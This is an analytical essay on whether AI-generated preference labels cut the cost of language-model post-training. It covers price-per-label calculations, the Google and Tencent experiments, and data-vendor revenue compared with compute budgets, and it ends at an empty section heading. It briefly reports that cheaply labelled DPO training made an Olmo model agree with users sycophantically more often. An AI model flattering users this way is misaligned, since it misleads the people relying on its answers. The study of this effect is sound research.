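# Did AI feedback make post-training cheaper? The evidence on costs and human labeling

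## What AI feedback replaces, and three meanings of "cheaper"

AI feedback is a method of training language models in which an AI model, instead of a person, judges which of several answers is best. It is used in post-training, the stage after a model learns to predict text, when developers train it to be useful, safe and good at tasks. At first, people were paid to make all of these judgments. Since 2022, developers have used AI models for a large part of the work.

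People in the field disagree about whether AI feedback made post-training cheaper. An AI judgment can cost a few cents or less, yet the companies that sell human-made training data to AI developers now earn billions of dollars. The disagreement is also moral. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented its version of AI feedback as a safety method, but some critics say it mainly sped up AI by making training cheap.

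The published arguments closest to that charge are mostly not about cost. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers, whose stated aim is to make AI systems do what people intend, did a great deal to advance AI capabilities. He lists Anthropic's move from human to AI feedback as one step in that history. His objection, which does not involve price, is that Anthropic let AI systems take over the checking of AI behavior when it should have designed ways for people to do it.

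Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, criticizes the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people supply the judgments. He argues that RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press to accept, and that ChatGPT's success then helped start a race for more powerful systems. Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF, addressed the same accusation in a 2023 essay, which is about RLHF and not AI feedback. He doubted that RLHF mattered much to ChatGPT. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he guessed that the effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had simply trained the model to imitate good dialogues. Ngo finds this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that its labelers preferred a small RLHF-trained model to a version of GPT-3 with over 100 times as many parameters. Christiano and Ngo disagree about how much feedback improved the product,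 and their dispute doesn't address what the feedback cost.

Others have made the claim about cost without the accusation. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes synthetic data (data that models produce) as "far cheaper and easier to iterate on" than human data, and credits it with spreading RLHF by making experiments cheaper. Scott Alexander complained in *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids* (2023) that paying thousands of crowdworkers to rate thousands of answers is expensive and slow. Together with Nielsen's argument, these remarks form the full charge that cheap judgments led to more post-training, which made better products, which drew in the money that sped up AI. The first link is a claim about cost, which one can test without settling the rest.

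### The one step that changes

Developers use RLHF because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Picking the better of two answers is much easier, and usually easier than writing a good one. RLHF turns many such choices into a score that a computer can calculate:

1. The developer takes a model that already follows instructions and samples two or more answers from it for each of many prompts.
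2. A judge compares the answers and records which is better. This record is a preference label.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on the labels, so that it can give any answer a score.
4. The first model answers many more prompts, the reward model scores every answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a judge will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labels as well as possible.

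AI feedback changes who does the comparing in step 2, and everything else can stay the same. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, built the human and AI versions side by side at Google. They gave a general-purpose language model instructions for the task, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a text with two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2. They took the label from the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next piece of text, rather than from a written verdict, which gave a graded label such as 60% to 40%. Because the order of the answers affected the model's choice, especially when the model was small, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also found that the labels agreed better with human ones if the model first wrote out its reasoning. One AI label therefore takes at least two runs of a model, and more text if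 the model writes out its reasoning, but no human labeling time.

Constitutional AI is the best-known method of this kind. In Anthropic's 2022 paper *Constitutional AI*, a model first revises its own answers according to a written list of principles and trains on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices train the reward model. Anthropic wrote that this took "far fewer human labels", which is a claim about the number of labels. The reward model still learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, and Lee and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not directly compare how well human and AI feedback work.

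Replacing human judges with AI saves less than it might seem to, because RLHF had already automated most of the judging. In the 2017 experiments that introduced the method, with Atari games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than one percent of what the system did. The same division of labor holds for language models. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer buys 50,000 labels, each comparing a pair of answers, and then samples a million answers during training. The reward model scores all million answers for the price of the computing. Using AI feedback instead of human labels would reduce the cost of the 50,000 comparisons used to train the reward model, but not the cost of the million scores.

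Developers have to keep renewing those labels, however. As the model changes, its answers become less like the ones the judges saw, and the reward model scores them less accurately. Lambert therefore stresses the need for labels on answers from the current family of models, and notes that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A developer that has to renew its labels more often benefits more from cheaper ones.

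One variant, direct-RLAIF, which Lee and colleagues introduced, requires neither label collection nor a reward model. Instead, a language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The developer has to run the language model on every sampled answer, so added computing costs can offset part of the savings on labels. To limit those costs, the team used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the judge.

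### Price per label, cost at equal quality, total bill

"Cheaper" can mean three things in this dispute, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Price per label is the cost of one judgment. Research papers usually report this figure, which can be estimated from just vendors' rates and the fees for running a model. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels are over ten times cheaper than human ones. The figure is incomplete for both kinds of label. Human labels also require a contract, long written instructions and a wait. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, where the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reach a final model. A buyer who discards a third of its labels pays 50% more for each one it uses.

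AI feedback still requires people to choose the judge's instructions and check its work. Lee and colleagues picked their prompts by measuring how often the AI labels agreed with existing human ones, on three to four thousand examples per task. They then paid human evaluators to compare the finished models. These costs are modest if a developer spreads them over enough labels, but may not be for a small project.

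Cost at equal quality is what a developer pays to reach a given level of model quality with human or AI feedback. It can differ substantially from the price per label. If AI labels cost a tenth as much but a developer needs three times as many to get an equally good model, the cost falls by a factor of 3.3 rather than 10. If the AI judge has a consistent bias, such as favoring long answers, more labels will only reinforce it, and some levels of quality may be out of reach at any price. Human judges have such biases too, so either kind of feedback could cost less at equal quality.

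Only an experiment that trains models both ways can measure this. Lee and colleagues came close to the ideal design by starting from the same model, using the same pairs of answers, and changing only the source of the labels. On summaries and helpful dialogue, human evaluators liked the two models' outputs about equally. Since the number of labels was also equal, the price ratio and the ratio of costs at equal quality should be roughly the same for those tasks. This is stronger evidence than a price list, but it comes from small models doing fairly simple work. We can infer little from it about tasks such as a long legal analysis that the AI judge can't itself assess.

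The total bill is everything a developer spends on post-training, including labels, example answers, new tasks, expert checks, computing and staff. To know how it changed, we would need a developer's accounts from before and after it adopted AI feedback. Vendors' revenues are a partial substitute. They show customers' combined spending on human data, but not their spending on computing or what they would have spent without AI feedback. Outsiders can't work out the answer from the training recipe either, because, as Lambert writes, the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

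### Why the share matters more than the ratio

A little arithmetic connects the price of a label to the total bill. Let labels make up a share s of the bill, and let their price fall by a factor k while the developer buys the same number of them and of everything else. Spending on labels drops from s to s/k, so the whole bill falls by

s − s/k = s(1 − 1/k).

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any particular developer.

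| Labels as a share of the bill | Bill falls by, if labels are 10 times cheaper | Bill falls by, if labels are 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 60% | 54% | 59.9% |

If labels make up 20% of the bill, a tenfold cut in their price saves 18%. Cutting the price by a further factor of 100 saves only about two percentage points more, because the total saving can't exceed the original 20%. Papers that report a price ratio of several hundred therefore add little to estimates of the saving beyond what papers reporting a ratio of ten provide. The saving depends far more on s, the share of the bill spent on labels, which developers do not publish.

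The saving also shrinks if people still do some of the labeling. When AI takes over a fraction f of the labels, the bill falls by f·s(1 − 1/k). If AI does half the labeling, the 18% saving drops to 9%.

All of this assumes that developers keep buying the same number of labels, which is doubtful when the price drops so far. For example, a developer might once have bought 10,000 labels at a dollar each, for $10,000. If the price falls to one cent and the developer now buys two million labels, its spending on labels doubles to $20,000. If labels were originally 20% of its total bill and nothing else changed, the bill rises by 20%, even though each label is 99% cheaper.

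A rising bill would refute the claim that developers now spend less on post-training, but not the charge that AI feedback speeds up AI development. A developer that gets 200 times the feedback for twice the money may well progress faster. Lambert also describes new teams that skip human preference data because it is so much trouble to collect, and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Some of these teams might never have paid for human labels, even without AI feedback. For them, AI feedback didn't reduce spending, but it may still have increased the amount of post-training that gets done.

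## The case that AI feedback cut costs

Researchers at Google, Tencent and universities have compared the prices of AI and human labels. In each comparison the AI labels were cheaper, by factors from about ten to several hundred. It is harder to show that they work as well as human ones.

### Rebuilding the tenfold estimate

Lee and colleagues derived their figure of "over 10x" from two public price lists. For the AI label they used OpenAI's 2023 rates for GPT-4, although Google's own PaLM 2 did the labeling in their experiments. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written, a token being a word or part of a word. Judging a pair of summaries of a Reddit post took a prompt of 830 tokens on average, and the model wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. The team ran each pair in both orders, so one label cost

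2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) ≈ $0.06.

The cost of a human label is based on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so one label cost about $0.67 (304 × $0.11/50), about 12 times the AI price.

The AI figure is slightly too low because it covers only one reading of the prompt per order. The procedure in the paper needs two, one to produce the reasoning and another to get the verdict. Paying for both would raise the AI price to about 11 cents and cut the ratio to six. A buyer can avoid the extra charge by asking for the reasoning and the verdict in a single reply.

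Lee and colleagues say that their comparison leaves out annotator training, the difference in cost between experts and crowdworkers, and the cost of setting up the AI labeling. Including annotator training or using experts would raise the cost of human labels, while including setup would raise the cost of AI labels. The summary dataset holds 92,000 comparisons, which would cost about $62,000 to label with people and $5,300 with GPT-4. At the same rates, setting up the AI labeling by testing 11 prompts on the 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled examples would add roughly $2,200 in model fees and $2,300 for the human labels, excluding salaries. That would bring the total for AI labeling to nearly $10,000, about a sixth of the cost of human labeling.

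### The same sum at 2026 prices

Model prices have changed a good deal since 2023. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the mid-range GPT-6 Sol. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to a vendor's blog (Yotta Labs, 2026). The table shows what a label costs at these prices when the same 830-token prompt is run in both orders, with either 61 or 3,000 tokens of reasoning per run. The brackets show how many times cheaper each label is than the $0.67 human label.

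| Judge | Price per label, short verdict | Price per label, 3,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5.7 cents (12) | 41 cents (1.6) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.8 cents (37) | 25 cents (2.6) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3 cents (30) | 32 cents (2.1) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.45 cents (150) | 6.3 cents (11) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.02 cents (3,000) | 0.3 cents (210) |

The ratio ranges from about two to about 3,000, depending on which judge the developer picks and how long it reasons. With long reasoning, nearly all the cost is for the tokens the judge writes, and the best models' prices for these tokens have fallen only from $60 per million to $40 or $50. A top model that reasons at length therefore costs four to six times as much per label as GPT-4 did in the original calculation.

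Long reasoning may be unnecessary for simple tasks. In the Google experiment, short rationales raised the judge's agreement with human labels on summaries only from 76.1% to 77.5%, and sampling 16 rationales and averaging the verdicts lowered agreement. But those experiments predate models trained to reason, and developers who want to judge a long proof or a large program will probably have to pay for longer reasoning.

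Human labels also vary widely in price. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and an AI label at under $0.01. That makes the AI label at least 100 times cheaper, and sometimes over 1,000 times. Lambert marks these figures as estimates in his course slides, *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*. His example of an AI judge is GPT-4o, an older model, and a price under a cent is much more realistic for a short verdict than for a long one from a top model. But even Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning for 3,000 tokens on each ordering of the two responses, is about 40 times cheaper than a $10 human label.

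### A ratio of several hundred, for poor labels

One of the largest published ratios of human to AI labeling cost comes from Tencent. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) collected nine answers to each prompt, which make 36 possible pairs, and had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo compare them. They report an average cost of ¥0.32 per prompt for the AI and approximately ¥150 for people, about 470 times as much.

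Li and colleagues' figure for the cost of human labeling doesn't match their stated price of ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators labeling each one. At that price, the total would be 36 × ¥6.3, or ¥227. They don't explain the gap, but they may have calculated the total with two annotators per pair, which would cost ¥4.2 per pair and 36 × ¥4.2, or ¥151, in total. The ratio of human to AI cost is about 710 with three annotators and about 240 with one, as in the Google estimate. Much of the difference between "ten times" and "several hundred times" therefore comes from using a cheaper judge and from the number of people who label each pair.

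The AI's labels were poor. Human evaluators checked 500 pairs from each main category of prompt and found that the AI had picked the right winner in 58.6% of cases overall. Its accuracy was 78% on open questions but 48%, about chance, on multiple-choice questions, because it tended to favor detailed and well-styled answers whether or not they were correct. The model trained on these labels won more head-to-head comparisons than before, but the share of its answers that evaluators found satisfactory fell by 4.58%.

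Li and colleagues then gave the judge the correct answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so that it could check correctness before comparing style. Its accuracy on both rose to 80% or more, and a version of the model trained on the better labels, with some added safety data, gained 2.08% in satisfaction instead of losing ground. The price per prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, but that excludes the price of obtaining the correct answers. Many public datasets include them, but people may have to write them for a private dataset, in which case the developer replaces many human comparisons with a smaller number of human answers.

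The choice of judge probably explains part of the problem. Lambert says AI judging became reliable with GPT-4 and considers the GPT-3.5 generation too unreliable for it. A developer today could buy a far better judge for little money, so the experiment is weak evidence against current AI feedback. It does show that the price ratio can be very large even when the labels have little value.

### Cost at equal quality

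The Google experiment is better evidence, because it changed little besides the source of the labels. The model being trained was the smallest PaLM 2, and the largest PaLM 2 supplied the AI labels. Human evaluators then compared the results with a baseline that had not gone through reinforcement learning. The main scores are below, with length-adjusted scores in brackets because people tend to favor longer answers.

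| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% (59%) | 73% (61%) |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% (91%) | 76% (78%) |
| Reward model accuracy, summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Reward model accuracy, helpfulness | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Reward model accuracy, harmlessness | 69.7% | 72.1% |

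The small differences on summaries and helpfulness are not statistically significant. Evaluators who compared the two models' outputs side by side split 50–50 on summaries and 52–48 on helpful replies. AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness, the quality that Anthropic first used AI feedback to improve.

Reward models trained on human labels, however, predicted human preferences better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks, by eight points on helpfulness. This is partly because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. Lee and colleagues also found that this accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the finished model. When they compared two prompts for the AI judge, the prompt that led to the less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%) produced the summarizer that evaluators preferred 59% of the time. Evaluators' judgments of finished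 models should therefore count for more than reward model accuracy, though the accuracy gap is a reason for caution on tasks where nobody has compared finished models.

AI feedback worked even when a weak model did the labeling. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, against 78.0% for the largest version, and more than half the time it chose the answer in the same position after the two answers were swapped. Evaluators still preferred the summaries trained with its labels to the baseline's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% achieved with the largest version's labels. Developers can apparently save money on the labeling model as well as on human labelers, at least for a task as simple as summarization.

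Adding AI labels to human ones didn't improve the summarizer. When trained on both, it beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% with human labels alone, a difference that could easily be chance. For this task, then, AI labels seem to replace human labels without adding anything. But the AI judged the same pairs people had judged, so the experiment didn't test the main advantage of cheap labels, which is that one can buy many more of them. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting much more AI feedback than human feedback, but they didn't test it.

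On a fourth dataset, of human preferences collected by Stanford, neither kind of label produced a meaningful gain after the team corrected for length. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

### When writing an answer is cheaper than judging two

Some researchers doubt that AI comparisons are a good use of a strong model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues point out that having a language model compare answers may cost more than having it write one, whereas for humans comparing costs less. The model has to read two full answers to compare them, but only the question to write a demonstration, which is an example answer for another model to imitate.

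Whether they are right depends on the prices of reading and writing tokens. Suppose each answer is L tokens long, and ignore the question and the instructions. Judging two answers in both orders means reading 4L tokens, while writing a demonstration means producing L. In 2023, GPT-4 cost twice as much per token to write as to read, so judging cost about twice as much as writing a demonstration. Anthropic and OpenAI now charge five times as much per token for writing as for reading on all the current models in the table above. At those prices, judging costs about four-fifths as much as writing a demonstration if the judge gives only a short verdict. If the judge also writes out reasoning as long as an answer, judging costs more again.

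In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) measured what it cost to produce training data for school mathematics problems with GPT-4o. A demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. They also trained small models more than 1,000 times with different mixtures of the two. Demonstrations alone worked best below about 1,000 examples, but with larger budgets it was better to start with a small batch of demonstrations and spend more on preference labels. They had less evidence on the cost of human labels. They cite $0.67 as the cost of a label to Lee and colleagues, who had used existing datasets and taken the figure from a price list.

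Sharma and colleagues also tested the quality of the results by training several open models in two stages, first on demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then on comparisons by GPT-4. The second stage usually raised the models' scores by more than ten percentage points. GPT-4 also graded the final test, which should have favored the models trained on its preferences. Yet models trained only on GPT-4's demonstrations did as well or better, and adding its comparisons to those demonstrations helped little. This is probably because comparisons can only reinforce answers the weaker model already produces, whereas demonstrations can show it better ones.

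This is a good reason not to credit AI feedback with all the progress of open models, but it does little to weaken the claim that AI made post-training cheaper, because the alternative that Sharma and colleagues propose is also AI work at a similar price. They also warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. Their finding matters more for the charge that Constitutional AI sped up the field. If smaller teams could have gained as much by copying GPT-4's answers, post-training would have become cheap for them without AI comparisons. This doesn't apply to the leading developers, who, as Lambert notes, have no stronger model to copy.

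### Who gained

AI feedback most clearly benefits teams that could never have bought human preference data in quantity. At Lambert's prices, a $500,000 contract would buy 50,000 to 500,000 human labels. The same number of AI labels would cost at most $500 to $5,000, with no six-week wait. Lambert calls these teams "an entire population of people previously priced out".

These teams also had no free human data of the same kind to use. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Teams used synthetic datasets instead. Lambert credits UltraFeedback, the first prominent set of AI preference labels, with the spread of direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler training method that uses preference labels without a separate reward model. Collections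 of example answers also grew, from 52,000 prompts in Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 to about a million in the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 a year later.

The institute's more recent model shows that a well-documented project can now collect most of its preference data without human labelers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two main sources for this data, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the numbers. A GPT model judged 125,000 pairs of answers. In another 125,000, one answer came from a large Qwen model and the other from a version about one-fiftieth of the size, and the developers took the large model's answer as the better one without using a judge. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations. At Lambert's prices, judging the first group would have cost between $125,000 and well over $1 million with people, and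 less than $1,250 with an AI.

More of this data did not always help. The Olmo team found that the best amount varied by task, and that unfiltered pairs favored longer answers. The 2026 study found that after the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users sycophantically more than twice as often as before. Training on only the large-versus-small pairs, which had the cheapest labels, led to more sycophancy than training on only the GPT-judged pairs. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but a strong bias, which extra labels can't average out.

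Richer developers have kept buying some human labels. NVIDIA, which could afford either kind, trains its recent Nemotron models on a mixture of AI feedback and human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI. Lambert recommends that new teams try AI feedback first, and expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. He also reports research in which the best results came from sending the hard cases to people and the rest to an AI. Such a mixture is still cheaper than using only people, but by a much smaller factor than AI labels alone. If people label one pair in ten at $1 each and an AI labels the others at a cent each, the average label costs about 11 cents, which makes the mixture about nine times cheaper than human labels, compared with 100 times for AI labels alone.

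## The case that it did not: spending on human data has grown

The companies that sell human data have grown, which is the main evidence that the total cost of post-training has not fallen. If AI labels had replaced most human work in post-training, these companies should have shrunk. In 2024, Scale AI and Surge AI, then the two best-known vendors, earned about $2.1 billion between them. By mid-2026 a younger rival, Mercor, was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year on its own.

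### What the vendors earned

None of these companies publishes full accounts, so the evidence comes from press reports, investor research and the companies' own statements. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang) quotes Bloomberg's report of Scale's revenue. Contrary Research, which writes about private companies for investors, covers Surge and two newer vendors, Handshake and micro1. PYMNTS's *Surge AI Reportedly Targeting $1 Billion in First-Ever Fundraise* cites a slightly lower figure for Surge from Reuters. *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (Vinn and Hu, 2025) describes Surge's search for investors.

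Mercor's half-year results come from a financial document that The Information saw and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes in Chinese. Mercor's chief executive announced its latest funding in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), and *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) repeats his earlier statement about revenue. A run rate in the table is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

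| Date | Company | Figure | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Scale AI | About $870 million revenue | Reported | Zhu and Kang |
| 2024 | Surge AI | $1.2 billion revenue (over $1 billion in Reuters' account) | Reported | Contrary Research; PYMNTS |
| 2025 | Scale AI | $2 billion revenue | Projected | Zhu and Kang |
| July 2025 | Surge AI | Seeking up to $1 billion from investors | Reported | Vinn and Hu |
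| January–June 2026 | Mercor | $614 million revenue | Reported | 茄子 |
| June 2026 | Mercor | $2 billion run rate | Company-stated | Riley |
| 2026 | Handshake | $1 billion run rate | Reported | Contrary Research |
| August 2026 | micro1 | $500 million run rate | Reported | Contrary Research |
| November 2026 | Mercor | $750 million raised | Company-stated | Foody |
| End of 2026 | Mercor | $2.8 billion run rate | Projected | 茄子 |

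Scale's $2 billion figure was a forecast from before its business changed. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Contrary Research reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI then ended their contracts, amid doubts about Scale's neutrality. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) describes how, a year later, Scale appointed a former Google Cloud executive to lead a shift towards ordinary businesses. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI labs. Scale's troubles are poor evidence that AI feedback has replaced people, because much of its work went to competitors that also sell human labor.

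Surge has published no revenue figure since 2024, and as of August 2026 it had not announced that it had raised any money.

The Mercor figures are the most detailed, but the $2 billion run rate describes June alone. Over the first half of the year, Mercor earned at an annual rate of about $1.2 billion. Its half-year revenue reportedly grew 70% from a year earlier and exceeded its revenue for all of 2025. One of those two claims is probably wrong. Growth of 70% would put revenue at about $361 million in the first half of 2025, leaving less than $253 million for the second half. Revenue would have fallen just when Scale's former customers were looking for new suppliers.

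Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue on to the contractors who do the work. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, warns investors that the headline numbers are gross, so they include this money. Gross revenue is the right measure of what labs spend, since the labs pay all of it. The $750 million funding round is much weaker evidence of that spending. An undisclosed part of it bought shares from employees, and the rest reflects what investors expect rather than what labs have bought.

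Turing, another vendor, has a run rate of about $300 million, which brings the combined run rate of Mercor, Handshake, micro1 and Turing to $3.8 billion. If Surge and Scale still earned what they did in 2024, the total would be about $5.9 billion. *A Stargate for Data*, by the blogger willdepue, puts spending across all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, which is plausible given that sum. By that estimate, the market seems to have about tripled in two years, although the 2024 total of $2.1 billion leaves out the smaller vendors, so the comparison exaggerates the growth.

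### What the labs planned to spend

Vendor revenue includes sales to companies other than AI labs. Budgets from the labs themselves would be better evidence, but only fragments have leaked.

OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on human experts and training environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practice tasks, and expected this to reach $8 billion by 2030. The news site ForkLog reported these numbers, citing The Information, and also mentioned a rumor that Anthropic might spend up to $1 billion on environments in a year. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion. It also reports two contracts with Surge, $150 million from Meta in 2024 and over $100 million a year from Google. It estimates that the six top Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies.

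PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes another internal forecast, in which OpenAI expected the cost of acquiring training data to fall from $500 million a year to $200 million towards the end of the decade. The $200 million is a fortieth of the $8 billion in the other forecast. The two forecasts may cover different things, since "training data" could mean licensed text rather than expert work, and it is unclear which is more recent. If the lower one includes expert work, it supports the view that AI-generated data will replace much of what labs buy.

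Even the larger budget is small next to OpenAI's spending on computing. The company expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025), so $1 billion for experts and environments would be about 11% of that. Turing's chief executive gives a similar estimate for the industry, 10–20% of computing costs, though his company sells this kind of data.

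### Zhu and Kang's comparison with computing

Zhu and Kang compared the combined 2024 revenue of data vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the computing cost of training six leading models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The vendors' revenue was about 3.1 times larger. If that ratio described what developers spend, human data would be their largest expense, and AI feedback could hardly have made post-training cheap.

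However, the two sides of the ratio cover different things. Zhu and Kang count all of the vendors' revenue, regardless of the customer or the data's purpose. Scale's customers, for instance, included General Motors. But they count only the computing used for each model's final training run. Before that run, developers also do many experiments, make failed attempts and train smaller versions of the model, and they buy human data for that work too.

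The omission is large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $6 billion on computing in 2024, including $1.8 billion on running models for users. That leaves around $4.2 billion for training and research at one company, twice the combined revenue of Scale and Surge from all of their customers. Zhu and Kang say that they measure the marginal cost of final runs. That may be the right number for someone deciding whether to repeat a finished run with new data, but it does not show how a developer divides its budget.

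They also report that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The first figure can't be the growth in total spending. Scale and Surge totaled $2.1 billion in 2024, so 88-fold growth would put the whole market at about $24 million in 2023, when both companies already served major labs. Zhu and Kang attribute the result to Mercor, whose run rate rose from $1 million to $100 million at record speed. But that increase is small next to a total of over $2 billion, so Mercor could drive the result only if the calculation averages the companies' growth rates, counting a tiny vendor as much as a giant one. Zhu and Kang don't expect such growth to last.

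Their post ends with two models whose developers published training costs. MiniMax, a Chinese company, spent about $500,000 on computing for the reinforcement learning that produced MiniMax-M1, using about 140,000 training items. Zhu and Kang estimate that having people label those items would have cost $100 each, or $14 million in total, which is 28 times the computing cost. They acknowledge that the items might instead have come from another model. In that case, MiniMax never paid the $14 million, and the example would support the view that AI made post-training cheaper, because it shows how much a developer can save by avoiding human labor.

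MiniMax had to disclose its spending before its shares went on sale in January 2026. Epoch AI found from those disclosures that the company spent $142 million on computing for research and development in the first nine months of 2025. Even the hypothetical data bill of $14 million would be only about a tenth of that.

The second model, SkyRL-SQL, turns questions into database queries. It cost $360 in computing and used 600 training examples, which Zhu and Kang value at $60,000, or 167 times as much. They note that the data would still cost more than the computing even if their prices were ten times too high. This comparison applies to a small project that tunes a model someone else built. Such projects gain the most from replacing human labels, because data accounts for nearly all of their cost.

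### The same comparison in 2026

Spending on computing has since grown much faster than vendor revenue. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. These figures come from its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone, it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

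Mercor received 91% of its first-half revenue from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. That was about $560 million from all the labs combined, or about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the same months. The table shows this alongside the earlier comparisons.

| Human data | Computing | Data as a share of computing |
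|---|---|---|
| Vendors' revenue, 2024 | Final training runs of six models | 310% |
| Scale and Surge's revenue, 2024 ($2.1 billion) | OpenAI's training and research, 2024 ($4.2 billion) | 50% |
| OpenAI's planned spending on experts and environments, 2025 ($1 billion) | OpenAI's expected spending on training, 2025 (over $9 billion) | About 11% |
| Mercor's revenue from labs, first half of 2026 ($560 million) | Anthropic's total, first half of 2026 ($8.9 billion) | 6% |

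Only the OpenAI row for 2025 compares a company's spending on data with its own spending on computing, and it uses planned rather than actual figures. The Mercor row compares sales to many labs with one lab's costs, which makes human data look bigger, but it leaves out every other vendor, which makes human data look smaller. Anthropic's total also includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 put about 60% of Anthropic's computing in research and development. At that split, the 6% would become about 10% of research and development computing, and somewhat more if serving customers now takes a larger share, as Anthropic's fourteenfold growth in revenue suggests.

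Across the whole market, spending on data is also small compared with spending on computing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Adding Anthropic's computing spending for the first nine months brings the total to about $69 billion. The $7 billion estimate for all data vendors is about a tenth of that total, which excludes every other lab's computing. Zhu and Kang had expected data costs to keep rising rapidly while growth in computing might slow. Instead, computing has grown faster, tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, while vendor revenue roughly tripled over two years.

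Developers' published accounts have no separate line for human data. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three developers has lines for research computing, running models for customers, staff and "other". Epoch could not separate staff from "other" at Anthropic, so spending on human data there is an unknown part of the $2.9 billion that covers both, out of $9.7 billion spent in 2025. "Other" makes up 27% of total spending at MiniMax and 15% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. If all data bought from outside falls under "other", its share of total spending must be lower than those percentages, because "other" also includes ordinary business costs. Human data may, however, be a much larger share of spending on post-training alone.

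### What revenue cannot show

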